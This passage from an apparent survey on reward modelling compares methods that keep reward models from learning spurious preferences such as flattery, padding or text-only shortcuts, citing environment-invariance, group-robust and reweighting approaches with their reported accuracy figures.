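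Environment-based selection needs no list of attributes, but it needs labelled environments in which the spurious correlation differs. If every group of raters favoured flattery equally, flattery could belong to an invariant set. Wang and colleagues' method could still remove it, because someone can list flattery as an undesirable attribute.

Comparing environments has an advantage over naming spurious features when nobody knows what those features are. POVID's inserted details are an example. After Li and colleagues balanced the length of preferred and rejected answers in the test data, models that never saw the images still performed well, so the text contained other shortcuts. Testing reward models on the other datasets exposed the problem without requiring a list of those shortcuts.

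The approaches can also be combined by comparing datasets to find attributes worth examining. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowers an answer's win rate on LMArena by 31 percentage points, often because users prefer an unsafe answer, whereas HH-RLHF raters favour deflecting unethical requests. Swapping the labels of the 1,000 LMArena pairs that most strongly showed the preference against refusal raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, without hurting its performance on other tests. The researchers still had to judge which sign was right, since the comparison showed only that the datasets conflicted.

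### Reward learning with groups and environments

*Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024) directly applies invariance across environments, but its method learns rewards from demonstrations of behaviour instead of comparisons. The method keeps demonstrations from different training settings separate because pooling them could introduce spurious correlations into the learned reward.

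Methods for groups of raters more often optimise a worst case. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes Group Robust Preference Optimization as training on separate preference datasets under the weighting that gives the highest loss. MaxMin-RLHF learns a reward model for each group and optimises for the group with the lowest reward. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) report that MaxMin-RLHF does poorly when that group is a minority, and that learning traits the groups share raises win rates by up to 20%. These methods protect groups whose preferences really differ, but if every group favours padding, optimising for the worst-served group does not penalise it.

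*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) uses labelled comparisons from one domain and unlabelled text from another to train a representation that predicts the labels and has a similar distribution in both domains. Accuracy rose from 62.1% to 66.1% when preferences were transferred from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 67.1% to 70.3% when they were transferred from clean to noisy text. But matching distributions cannot reveal a reversed preference in the new domain, for the same reason that blood tests alone could not reveal the sign of γ_e.

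Li and colleagues train on one dataset at a time and use the others only for testing. They train a second reward model that cannot see the images, then give each pair the weight

L_t / (L + L_t),

where L_t is the loss of the text-only model and L that of the full model. Pairs that the text alone explains count for little. Average accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar ones fell from 91.4% to 90.2%. The method does not need a name for each shortcut, but the researchers must know that the shortcuts lie in the text.

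The reweighted reward model also selected better answers than the standard one on a test of answers about images. Without any selection, a model scored 73.3. Its score fell to 69.6 when a standard reward model trained on POVID chose the best of 64 answers. With the reweighted reward model, its score was 73.8.
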